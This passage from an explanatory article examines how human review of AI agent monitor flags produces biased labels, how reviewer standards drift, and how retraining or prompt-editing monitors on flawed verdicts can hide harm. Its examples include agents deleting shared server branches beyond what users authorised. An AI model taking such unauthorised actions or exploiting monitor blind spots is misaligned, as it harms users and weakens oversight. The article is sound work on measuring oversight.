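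On the 2014–2015 data, the classifier trained on investigators' verdicts was better at picking cards to check. On average, 32% of the cards it put forward were fraudulent, against 25% for the classifier trained on older transactions. But it was worse at ranking transactions in general, placing a random fraud above a random genuine transaction 87% of the time, compared with 94% for the other classifier. Averaging the two classifiers' scores raised the share of fraudulent cards among those put forward to 37%. Verdicts on flagged cases are useful for sorting the most suspicious cases but are a poor guide to the rest.

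Dal Pozzolo and colleagues could combine the two because banks have a second source of labels. Cardholders receive statements and dispute charges they don't recognise, and the bank eventually treats undisputed transactions as genuine. Few users get a comparable statement of everything an agent did, so a developer who counted every action without a complaint as harmless could mislabel all 40 harmful actions that never got a verdict.

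Retraining on biased labels can also fail outright. *PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest in which a model scores images for quality problems. People review the images it escalates, but label those it passes mainly through audits. The researchers compared ways of choosing past examples for retraining by measuring what share of bad images the model would miss if it passed the lower-scored half. In the final month, it would have missed 15.6% after retraining on random past examples and 71.9% after retraining on examples it had apparently got wrong.

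The researchers attribute the collapse to overfitting on distorted labels. In a longer, six-month test, they mixed several kinds of example but kept the batch close to the natural balance of good and bad items. The average miss rate fell to 13.3%, compared with 17.7% for random examples. These were offline tests on one kind of image problem, so we can infer little about agents from the exact figures. But the tests show that the intuitive approach of training on a model's mistakes can fail badly when people see only some of those mistakes.

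### Inverse-probability weighting

If a developer knows the chance that each action had of being reviewed, the reviewed actions can stand in for the others. An action with a 1-in-10 chance of review counts ten times when a reviewer opens it. Write qᵢ for the chance that action i gets a review, and let yᵢ be 1 if the action is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then:

Estimated number of harmful actions = sum of yᵢ / qᵢ over all reviewed actions

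A harmful action contributes 1/qᵢ when someone reviews it, which happens with probability qᵢ, and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is therefore 1, so the estimate is right on average. This is inverse-probability weighting, which survey statisticians also call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Ensign and colleagues used a version of this method to stop the runaway patrols. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days, the system discards 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those in B. With that change, the simulated shares settled around the correct values.

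The method works only if every action has some chance of review. In the running example, the 500 top-scored flags have a review probability of 1 and all other actions have a probability of 0. The weighted estimate is then the number of harmful actions among the opened flags, at most 60, because no weight can represent an action nobody could have reviewed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that requiring some chance of review for every case is rarely reasonable under selective labels, since people always decide the easiest cases the same way. Agent products often break this requirement by design. For example, Claude Code's auto mode lets edits inside the project run without sending them to the classifier.

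Reweighting labels by review probabilities estimated after the fact can make detection worse. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues reweighted their investigators' verdicts, the share of flagged cards that were fraudulent fell from 32% to 26%. They attribute the drop to the close link between a transaction's risk and its chance of review, which gave the most likely frauds the smallest weights. Reweighting did help in a check where they drew the labels at random from transactions over €500.

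Choosing the probabilities in advance is safer. A random audit samples actions with a known probability, whether or not the monitor flagged them. Gao and colleagues record that probability with each label, along with whether the label came from an escalation or an audit. They also cap very large weights, which makes estimates steadier but can leave some bias.

### Two audits of the running example

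Suppose reviewers draw 50 of the 500 unopened flags at random. Those 500 flags include 20 harmful actions, so the audit should find 2. Each of these represents 10 harmful actions, which gives the correct total of 20.

One audit of this size is imprecise. It has about a 12% chance of finding no harmful actions, which would suggest that the unopened flags are all safe, and about a 13% chance of finding 4 or more, which would put the estimated total at 40 or above. Repeating the audit weekly and pooling the results would soon narrow the range, provided the agent and the monitor stayed much the same.

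If the 50 audits come out of the same 500 reviews, reviewers have to skip the 50 lowest-scored flags they would otherwise have opened. Assuming that higher scores mean more risk, 2 to 6 of those flagged actions (4% to 12%) are harmful. The random audits should find 2 harmful actions, so reviewers would see at most about 4 fewer than they would without the audits.

Unflagged actions are much harder to audit. Only 20 of the 99,000 are harmful, so reviewers should expect one harmful action per 4,950 reviews. The median time for the most informative prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study was 33 seconds. At that rate, 4,950 reviews would take about 45 hours.

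A developer might settle for 1,000 reviews, which have an 82% chance of finding nothing. But if 0.3% of unflagged actions were harmful, 1,000 random reviews would still find nothing about 5% of the time. The usual 95% upper limit is therefore 0.3%, or about 297 harmful actions among the 99,000. Together with the 80 that the monitor flagged, that would mean a recall of only 21%. Finding nothing in 1,000 reviews is thus consistent with a recall of 21%, the true 80%, or 100%.

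If the audit found one harmful action, it would count as 99 in the estimate, and the estimated recall would drop from 100% to 45%. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical screening. In their example, finding two ill patients with normal scans instead of one lowers the corrected recall from 87% to 77%. They also calculated that one missed case would have lowered the corrected recall reported in a published cervical cancer study from 100% to 70%.

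Reviewers' false alarms are a serious problem when nearly everything in the audit is harmless. In the running example, reviewers wrongly confirm 5 of the 440 harmless actions they open, or about 1.1%. At that rate, an audit of 4,950 unflagged actions would produce about 56 wrong confirmations and, on average, less than one correct one. Taken at face value, these confirmations would imply more than 1,100 harmful actions where there are only 20. A second, more careful review of every confirmation is therefore essential, and it is practical because there are fewer than 60 to check.

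### Sampling by risk score

An audit can find more harm if it favours actions that the monitor scored just below its threshold. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) examines how to choose which insurance claims to investigate. Always investigating the most suspicious claims can stop the investigator from learning the true pattern of fraud, while choosing purely at random catches little fraud. The paper describes a compromise in which a claim's chance of investigation rises with its predicted risk.

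Tilting the sample toward riskier actions involves a trade-off. Suppose the riskiest tenth of the unflagged actions contains 15 of the 20 harmful ones, and reviewers can audit 1,000 actions. The table compares three ways of dividing the reviews. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimated number of harmful actions, a measure of the estimate's typical error.

| How reviewers divide 1,000 audits | Harmful actions they should find | Typical error in the estimated total |
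|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all unflagged actions | 0.2 | 44 |
| 500 in the riskiest tenth, 500 elsewhere | 0.8 | 34 |
| 900 in the riskiest tenth, 100 elsewhere | 1.4 | 68 |

Splitting 1,000 reviews evenly between the riskiest tenth of actions and the rest finds about four times as many harmful actions as the uniform audit and gives a better estimate of their total number. Putting 900 reviews in the riskiest tenth finds still more but makes the estimate much worse, because each action outside that tenth has only a 1-in-891 chance of review. The reviewed sample usually includes none of the 5 harmful actions there, and each one it does include adds 891 to the estimate. No division of 1,000 reviews gives a precise estimate when harmful actions are this rare.

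The US Internal Revenue Service has the same two aims when it selects tax returns to audit. It wants to recover unpaid tax and learn how common non-compliance is. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) used the agency's audit data to test a method that does both. The method brought in comparable revenue and kept the population estimate unbiased, but the estimate was more variable.

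Investigators may resist audits. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say that fraud investigators would ignore requests to check transactions that are probably genuine, because each check leaves a riskier transaction unexamined. People triaging agent flags have the same reason to skip audit cases that look harmless, and if they do, the probability that a given case is reviewed is no longer known. A separate audit budget, with its own reviewers, would help prevent this.

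### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

Selection bias also affects Anthropic's comparison of permission modes in real use. The comparison covered only sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for.

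A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured how severe the harm was, with 0 for a reversible change on the user's machine, 7 for something like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The 6.3% and 2.4% refer to severity 7 and above. Manual sessions also did worse at every other severity cutoff Anthropic tested, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of cutoff.

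Anthropic concludes that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions. To support this, the comparison would have to include how often the pipeline flags sessions in each mode, because the share of all sessions with detected harm is the flag rate multiplied by the share of flagged sessions that are harmful. If the pipeline flags 1% of sessions in both modes, 10,000 manual sessions contain about 6.3 detected cases and 10,000 auto mode sessions contain 2.4. If it instead flags 3% of auto mode sessions, they contain 7.2, more than the manual sessions. Auto mode has more detected harm if its flag rate exceeds about 2.6 times the manual rate.

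Anthropic reports neither the flag rates nor the number of sessions in each mode, so readers can't rule this out or tell how much of the gap might be chance. A higher flag rate in auto mode is plausible because the agent works for longer without interruption, which gives the pipeline more actions to flag. If many of those flags were false alarms, they would lower the percentage of harmful sessions without making anyone safer. The pipeline might also flag dangerous attempts that auto mode had blocked, which would lower the percentage too but reflect a real safety benefit.

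The data also comes only from users who consented to its use. Companies with sensitive production systems, where an agent can do the most serious damage, may be less willing to share their data. This would bias the comparison between manual and auto mode only if it affected the two groups of users differently, but it means the percentages may not represent Claude Code users as a whole.

The study of 1,053 testers avoids these problems because the vendor recorded a decision on every planted command, flagged or not. For real sessions, Anthropic could publish the flag rate for each mode and grade a random sample of unflagged sessions from both. Serious harm is probably rare among unflagged sessions, so that sample would have to be large.

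## How reviewers' standards change over time

Verdicts from different months are comparable only if reviewers apply the same standard throughout. Reviewer drift is a change over time in how the same reviewers judge the same kind of action. If reviewers confirm 50 of 500 flags one month and 35 of 500 a few months later, the agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have become more lenient.

Reviewers' standards could change over time for four reasons. When harmful actions become rare, reviewers may miss more of them, or they may start to count milder actions as harmful. They may also revise their criteria as they see new cases, or defer to a machine's score or explanation. Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than reviewing agents' actions.

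### Missing rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also found it in radiologists and airport screeners, so training doesn't remove it.

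Signal detection theory separates two possible explanations: a change in sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from non-targets, and a change in criterion, which is how much evidence the person requires before calling something a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose sharply (a standardised effect of 1.80, 95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

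Inattention may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Either inattention or a raised criterion could explain the decline within a session among Anthropic's 1,053 testers. Shorter shifts might restore attention but would do little to lower the criterion.

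### Widening the category

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite effect. In the first study, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from purple to blue, was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the judgments of students who saw a constant mix did not change.

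In further studies, the effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or offered a bonus for consistency. It also appeared when students judged whether faces were threatening.

In the study closest to triage, 84 students approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, as a university ethics board would. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that would make them itch and describe it as a natural remedy for itching. Similarly, as an agent's behavior improves, its reviewers might start confirming actions they used to dismiss, and the confirmation rate would then understate the improvement.

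Students also showed the reverse effect, calling fewer of the borderline dots blue when blue dots became more common. A better monitor sends reviewers a higher share of harmful actions, which could make them more lenient about borderline ones.

The running example, in which reviewers open 500 flags and 60 are harmful, shows how much either shift could matter. Suppose the reviewers' sensitivity stays the same but their criterion moves up or down by half a standard deviation, in the units of signal detection theory.

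| Reviewers' criterion | Harmful actions confirmed (of 60) | Harmless actions confirmed (of 440) | Total confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires more evidence | 34 | 1 | 35 |
| As in the running example | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Requires less evidence | 53 | 17 | 70 |

The number of confirmations could therefore halve or double between the two extremes with no change in the agent.

### Which effect prevails

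Feedback largely determines which way people's standards shift, according to *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021). The study repeated the dot task with 51 people, each of whom did it once with feedback after every answer and once without. The share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% partway through. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more when they didn't.

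Lyu and colleagues suggest that people adjust their answers based on whatever information they have. Without feedback, they notice that they keep answering "no" and compensate by answering "yes" more often. With feedback, they learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they answer "yes" less often. Past feedback can also carry over. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had already done the task with feedback didn't widen the category when they later did it without feedback.

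The kind of task matters too. Caruso and colleagues combined studies in which people searched for a target, and found that feedback made the low-prevalence effect larger. They also describe experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, where removing feedback eliminated the bias towards "no" but didn't reliably widen the category. Judging a single command resembles the dot task, while looking for one bad step in a long transcript is closer to visual search.

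Agent reviewers rarely learn whether each verdict was right, which makes them more likely to widen what they count as harmful. The feedback they do get is likely to be mainly about false alarms, because a user may complain within minutes about a blocked harmless action, while a harmful action that was wrongly dismissed may never come to light. If so, reviewers will probably require more evidence and miss more harm. A widely known incident could temporarily have the opposite effect. These predictions are based on laboratory results, and researchers have yet to test them on agent actions.

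### Revising the criteria

Reviewers can also change their standards because of what they see, regardless of how common it is. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners develop automated checks for a language model's output. The model had extracted well-known people and other entities from 100 tweets, and the practitioners graded its answers as good or bad.

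Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them initially failed any answer containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later wanted to accept answers in which most entities were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria partly by grading.

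The study shows that criteria can change within a single sitting, but it was small and each session lasted about an hour, so it can't show how much they change over months. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which describes three studies of people checking a computer-using agent, also lists users' changing criteria for correctness among the difficulties.

A reviewer might dismiss flags for deleting old branches on a shared server until one deletion destroys a colleague's unfinished work. After that, the reviewer might confirm any such flag unless the user had named the branch. The log would then contain opposite verdicts on nearly identical actions.

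### Deferring to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors: following incorrect advice and overlooking a problem the machine didn't flag.

The effect can be large even among experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

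What the AI shows reviewers also affects their judgments. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences with various kinds of help from a second AI. On the 280 sentences where the second AI was least confident, people who saw only its search results and quoted evidence were more accurate than people without help when its verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%), and no less accurate when it was wrong. People who also saw its reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when the verdict was right, but significantly less accurate than people without help when it was wrong.

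These effects changed as the raters gained practice. In a later round, raters without help were more accurate than before, and showing raters the evidence no longer improved their accuracy. Showing the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered their overall accuracy. The same review screen can therefore have different effects a few months apart.

Reviewers also disagree less when disagreeing takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. If a company starts requiring a written reason for confirmations but not for dismissals, it should expect the extra effort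 alone to lower the confirmation rate.

Not every study finds over-reliance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and did not significantly change it when the model was wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts working on realistic tasks, and the survey suggests that participants in many of the other studies had little incentive to check the AI carefully. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists are a strong counterexample, since they were experts reading real medical images and still over-relied on the AI.

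Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's advice, makes reviewers' standards drift when that advice changes. If a developer updates the monitor or adds an explanation to each flag, reviewers may start judging the same actions differently. This could affect OpenAI's security team, for instance, which receives an AI agent's analysis with each case. One precaution is to have reviewers record a verdict before they see the machine's, which *Trusting the Tool* says reduces over-reliance.

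### Evidence from people overseeing agents

The experiments on prevalence used images, coloured dots, faces and one-paragraph proposals, and those on automation bias mostly used medical scans, facts and figures. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a similar limitation in the wider field, where controlled studies mostly use artificial verification tasks. An agent's action is harder to judge than the colour of a dot because the right verdict depends on what the user authorised.

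Studies of people overseeing agents show that reviewers are poor judges of their own accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing coding agents ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, even though the share of defects they found varied substantially. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a redesigned interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

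Asking reviewers whether their standards have changed is therefore unlikely to reveal much. The best direct evidence of change among people approving agents' requests comes from *Habituation at the Gate* and from practitioners' own reports, and neither isolates a cause.

### Re-reviewing old cases

Suppose confirmations fall from 50 to 35 out of 500. Either of two changes could cause this drop. The queue could now contain 40 harmful actions instead of 60, with reviewers applying the same standard as before, in which case they wrongly dismiss 10 harmful actions. Or the queue could still contain 60, with reviewers requiring more evidence, as in the first row of the table above, in which case they wrongly dismiss 26.

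Blind re-review can separate the two. A developer mixes old cases into the current queue, without the earlier verdicts, and checks whether reviewers reach the same conclusions. The reviewers need to see only what the original reviewers saw.

Some verdicts will change even if standards have not, because reviewers make random errors. If the reviewers in the running example judged their original 500 flags again, with the same error rates but errors independent of the first round, they would overturn about 16 of the 50 confirmations and about 16 of the 450 dismissals, so the number of confirmations would still be about 50. A developer who re-reviewed only the confirmations would see about a third of them overturned and wrongly conclude that the reviewers had become more lenient.

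Drift appears as an imbalance between overturned confirmations and overturned dismissals. If the reviewers now required more evidence, they would overturn about 24 confirmations but only 10 dismissals. An imbalance at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 40. Re-reviewing all 500 cases takes as long as reviewing a new batch, so a developer might instead re-review every confirmation and a random fifth of the dismissals, counting each of those dismissals five times. This takes less time but is less precise.

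Reviewers can separate drift in their standards from a change in policy by judging the old cases again, first under the old policy and then under the new one. Differences between the original verdicts and the first round come from the reviewers, and further differences in the second round come from the policy. If neither round shows a net change, the fall in confirmations probably comes from the agent or from a change in which actions are flagged. A new monitor can change which actions are flagged, and so can the allow rules that users add over time.

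### Double review and Cohen's kappa

In independent double review, two people judge the same action without seeing each other's verdict. The simplest measure is how often they agree, but two reviewers who dismiss nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept the same overall confirmation rate but assigned verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which two graders both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail 5, and split on the other 10. They agree on 90%, but chance would give 82%, so kappa is only about 0.44. If both graders always pass everything, kappa is undefined because the formula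 divides zero by zero.

Double review is good at detecting when one reviewer's standards drift away from a colleague's. Both see the same flags, so the agent can't cause a gap between their confirmation rates. Double review is much worse at detecting drift that both reviewers share. Two independent reviewers with the error rates in the running example would have a kappa of 0.64. Kappa would fall to 0.61 if the agent improved and the queue contained 40 harmful actions, and to 0.52 if both reviewers instead began to require more evidence. With 500 double reviews, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

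Kappa can also be high because reviewers saw the same AI suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled quotations from community discussions by theme. Without AI suggestions, a majority of five annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%. All five annotators agreed on 8% of the suggested labels without help and on up to 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted. If two reviewers see the monitor's score before they decide, their agreement may largely reflect that score.

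### Planted cases

Another way to detect shared drift is to plant cases with known answers. Airport security has done this for more than two decades with threat image projection. Software inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener decides whether to stop the bag. The screener then learns that the threat was artificial, and supervisors track what share of these threats each screener catches. Because the software inserted the threats, a fall in this rate can't be due to passengers carrying fewer weapons.

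For agents, a developer could plant a simulated session in which the user asks for a cleanup of local branches and the agent deletes branches on the server. Reviewing it after the supposed event puts nothing real at risk. The developer needs enough of these cases to distinguish a real change in recall from chance. With 25 planted violations a month, a fall in recall from 75% to 57% would mean that reviewers caught about 19 in the first month and 14 in a later one, which could easily be chance. With 100 a month, the same fall would be clear.

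But adding 100 violations to a queue of 500 real flags would raise the harmful share from 12% to 27%. Prevalence strongly affects people's criteria, so reviewers may judge this queue differently from an ordinary one. Planting fewer cases at a steady rate and pooling several months of results would reduce the distortion. If the remaining distortion were constant, changes in reviewers' standards would still be visible.

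Threat image projection also has blind spots that would carry over to agents:

- It measures detection only of the threats in its image library. A reviewer who catches every planted branch deletion may still miss a new way of leaking data.
- Screeners may learn to recognise artificial images. A simulated session could give itself away through an implausible username or a repository that nobody has heard of.
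- Planted threats reveal misses but not false alarms. Measuring those requires planted harmless cases as well, preferably ones that look suspicious.
- A planted flag bypasses the monitor, so a high catch rate says nothing about the harmful actions that the monitor fails to flag.

Planting cases may not make reviewers much better either, so it is better justified as a way to measure their performance than to improve it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

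Together, planted cases and re-review can distinguish the main explanations for a fall in confirmations.

| Why confirmations fell | Old cases judged under the old policy | Old cases judged under the new policy | Planted violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent improved | No net change | No net change | Caught as often |
| The policy became more permissive | No net change | Fewer confirmations | Caught as often, if the new policy still forbids them |
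| Reviewers require more evidence | Fewer confirmations | Fewer confirmations | Caught less often |

More than one row can apply at once, since an improvement in the agent makes harm rarer and may itself cause reviewers to drift.

### When a change in standards is an improvement

Reviewers' original standard may have been wrong, which is a reason not to hold them to it. A reviewer who starts confirming flags on vague branch deletions after seeing one destroy a colleague's work has learned something about the risk. Shankar and colleagues' results suggest that nobody can write complete criteria before seeing what the system does. One of their participants twice gave an output a bad grade only to match earlier grades, which kept the labels consistent but meant they no longer reflected what the participant thought.

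A developer can't tell from measurements of drift whether the new standard is better, but can check whether reviewers can state the new criterion and whether colleagues who see the same cases accept it. If both are true, the developer can write the criterion into the policy and apply it to everyone. If reviewers can't explain why they now dismiss flags they used to confirm, the change is more likely due to habit or deference to the monitor.

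Each decision should therefore record the version of the policy in force when it was made. Suppose version 3 allows an agent to delete old branches on a server when the user asks for a cleanup, and version 4 requires the user to name them. Without version numbers, a dismissal under version 3 and a confirmation under version 4 look like two reviewers disagreeing about the same action. A developer who averages them teaches the monitor that such deletions are acceptable about half the time. Recording the version lets the developer find the branch deletions that reviewers dismissed under version 3 and either relabel them or leave them out.

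Reviewers' standards can drift even when the policy stays the same, so the record should also include the date, the reviewer, and any score or explanation the reviewer saw. The developer can then check whether verdicts shifted when a new reviewer joined or when the monitor started showing its reasoning.

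## Using triage decisions to update the monitor

In the running example, the reviewers opened 500 flags, and 440 of them concerned harmless actions. The obvious use for their verdicts is to reduce these false alarms. A developer can suppress a single alert, move the monitor's threshold, edit its written criteria, add examples to its prompt or retrain it. These options are listed roughly in order of how much a single verdict can affect, from least to most. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag, suppressing that alert may affect only repeats of the same action, while training the monitor on the dismissal can affect how it treats actions that nobody has ever judged.

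### Suppressing one alert

After a single dismissal, the developer can tell the monitor not to raise that alert again. The effect depends on how the monitor matches alerts. If a match requires the same command, repository and user request, a wrong dismissal lets through only exact repeats. If it requires only the same command, dismissing an alert about a branch deletion that one user wanted also suppresses the alert when the agent deletes a branch that another user didn't ask it to delete.

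Programmers have long experience of this with static analysis tools, which search source code for likely bugs without running it. They suppress a warning by adding a comment that covers a line, a block of code or a whole file. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,537 suppressions through the histories of open-source Python projects. It found that 59 of them had probably hidden later warnings by accident, with at least 184 warnings hidden in total. One file-wide suppression initially covered 3 warnings and later hid 56 more.

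File-wide suppressions accounted for 34 of the 59 cases but only 104 of the 1,873 suppressions in the projects' latest versions. In 36 cases, one programmer edited the file when the suppression was added and a different one edited it when the new warnings appeared, so the second may not have known that anything was hidden. Hu and colleagues suggest that tools show suppressed warnings again after a while so that developers can reconsider them. An agent monitor could do the same by giving each suppression an expiry date.

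### Moving the threshold

To adjust a threshold, the developer needs the monitor's scores and the reviewers' verdicts. Suppose the developer in the running example raises the threshold just enough to remove the 500 flags that reviewers had no time to open. The queue halves, and precision rises from 8% to 12%. But the monitor also stops flagging 20 harmful actions, so its recall falls from 80% to 60%. The log doesn't show this loss, because reviewers never opened those flags and so confirmed no violations below the new threshold.

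Wrong dismissals encourage this mistake. If reviewers dismiss harmful branch deletions that have low scores, low-scoring flags look even less worth opening, and the developer has more reason to raise the threshold. The monitor then stops flagging every kind of action with a similar score, which could include an upload of a password file. The change is easy to undo, though, because the threshold is a single number.

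### Editing the written criteria

If the monitor is a language model that follows written instructions, the developer can read the verdicts and revise those instructions. Anthropic ships Claude Code's classifier with a fixed template and three parts that users can edit: which systems to trust, what to block, and which exceptions to allow. After seeing many dismissed branch deletions, a developer might add an exception for "routine cleanup of old branches". If a few of those dismissals were wrong, the exception would carry the error into every session, and the model might also apply it to old tags or databases. Because the exception is written in ordinary language, though, a colleague can read it and object.

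*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) automates this kind of editing for a large company's security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks on its network. A language model writes a triage guide summarising 100 past alerts of one type, each with an analyst's decision to dismiss or escalate it. An agent then applies the guide to small batches of alerts, giving priority to those it wrongly dismissed, and a model revises the guide to fix the errors. Finally, the system discards every version that dismisses any alert the analysts had escalated, and keeps the most accurate of the rest. If no version survives, all alerts go to people.

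Chen and colleagues tested the guides on 150 later alerts of each of four types. For three types, the agent escalated every alert that analysts had escalated. For the fourth, suspicious programs running on a computer, it escalated 81% of them. The same model escalated 77% without a guide, but only 49% with GEPA and 58% with ACE, two general-purpose methods that optimise for accuracy without protecting recall. Learning from analysts' verdicts can therefore make a monitor worse at catching threats.

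Some of the perfect scores also rest on very few cases. One later test set contained only 5 threats, and catching all 5 is compatible with a true recall of about 55%. In another, the agent caught all 19 threats but dismissed only about 47% of the harmless alerts, down from about 90% in the sample it had learned from. Failing to dismiss harmless alerts is safer than missing threats, but it leaves more work for analysts.

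The rule against missing an escalated alert covers only the actions that reviewers escalated. In the running example, these are 45 harmful actions and 5 harmless ones. A version that ignored all 15 wrongly dismissed actions would pass, and would score higher on accuracy than a version that flagged them. Chen and colleagues treat disagreements between analysts as differences in operational judgement rather than as errors, and rebuild the guide from recent verdicts whenever its accuracy drops. This keeps the guide up to date with real changes, such as an attack that becomes harmless once the company blocks it at the firewall, but the guide would also change if reviewers had only become more lenient.

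### Adding examples to the prompt

The developer can add past cases and their verdicts to the monitor's prompt so that the model can infer the pattern. A wrong dismissal then has a large influence, because it might be one of only ten examples in the prompt, compared with one of 500 in a training set built from the whole log.

It is also hard to predict how far the model will generalise from an example. Suppose the prompt includes a case where an agent was asked to "clean up old branches" and deleted one, and the reviewer dismissed the flag. The model might then treat all branch deletions as safe, or treat any vague request as authorising any deletion. If the reviewer gave a reason, adding it to the prompt would reduce this ambiguity.

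Prompts also tend to grow, since adding a case is easier than deciding which old one to remove. ACE adds written lessons rather than raw cases, but its prompts also grew, reaching 18,000 to 58,000 tokens (fragments of words) in Chen and colleagues' comparison, while REFINE's guides stayed below 8,000. On the alerts about suspicious programs, ACE caught 99% of threats in the sample it learned from but 58% of later ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to rules that fitted the old sample too closely.

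### Retraining on the verdicts

Retraining uses the whole log and can change the score of any action. It is common in security operations, according to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026).

The harm from the 15 wrong dismissals depends on whether they have something in common. If reviewers miss a quarter of the harmful actions of every kind, the retrained monitor underestimates every risk by about a quarter but still ranks the kinds of action in nearly the right order. Lowering the threshold would largely correct for this underestimate.

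Now suppose that 100 of the 500 opened flags concern deletions of branches on a shared server, and that 20 of these deletions went beyond what the user authorised. Reviewers confirm 5 of those 20 and dismiss the other 95 deletions. Among the remaining 400 flags, they correctly confirm all 40 harmful actions and wrongly confirm 5 others. The totals are still 45 correct confirmations and 15 wrong dismissals.

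A monitor trained on this log learns that 5% of branch deletions are violations, compared with 11% of other flagged actions, when the true figures are 20% and 10%. The monitor therefore moves the most dangerous kind of action to the bottom of the queue, where reviewers stop opening it, so they also miss the 5 violating deletions they would have caught before. It may also lower the scores of similar actions that have no verdicts, such as deleting old tags or test servers.

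If the new monitor stopped flagging branch deletions, it would catch only 40 of the 60 harmful actions, or 67%. Judged by the log, the change would still look like an improvement, because the monitor would flag 45 of the 50 confirmed violations, an apparent recall of 90%, and reviewers would have a fifth fewer flags to check.

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system at the security company Sophos whose classifier predicts whether analysts would investigate an alert, based largely on how often they investigated similar alerts over the past day, week and month. The system updates its counts of analysts' decisions within five minutes, so a run of wrong dismissals can lower the scores of similar alerts long before anyone retrains the classifier.

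Over six months the system closed 61% of alerts before an analyst saw them, with an estimated false-negative rate of 1.36%. To get that estimate, Turcotte and colleagues sent analysts a sample of the alerts that the system would have closed, drawn equally from every category so that rare kinds were also checked. This kind of random audit also provides new labels for later training. But the error rate is measured against the analysts' own verdicts, so if analysts wrongly dismiss a certain kind of alert, the system will be counted as correct when it closes those alerts too.

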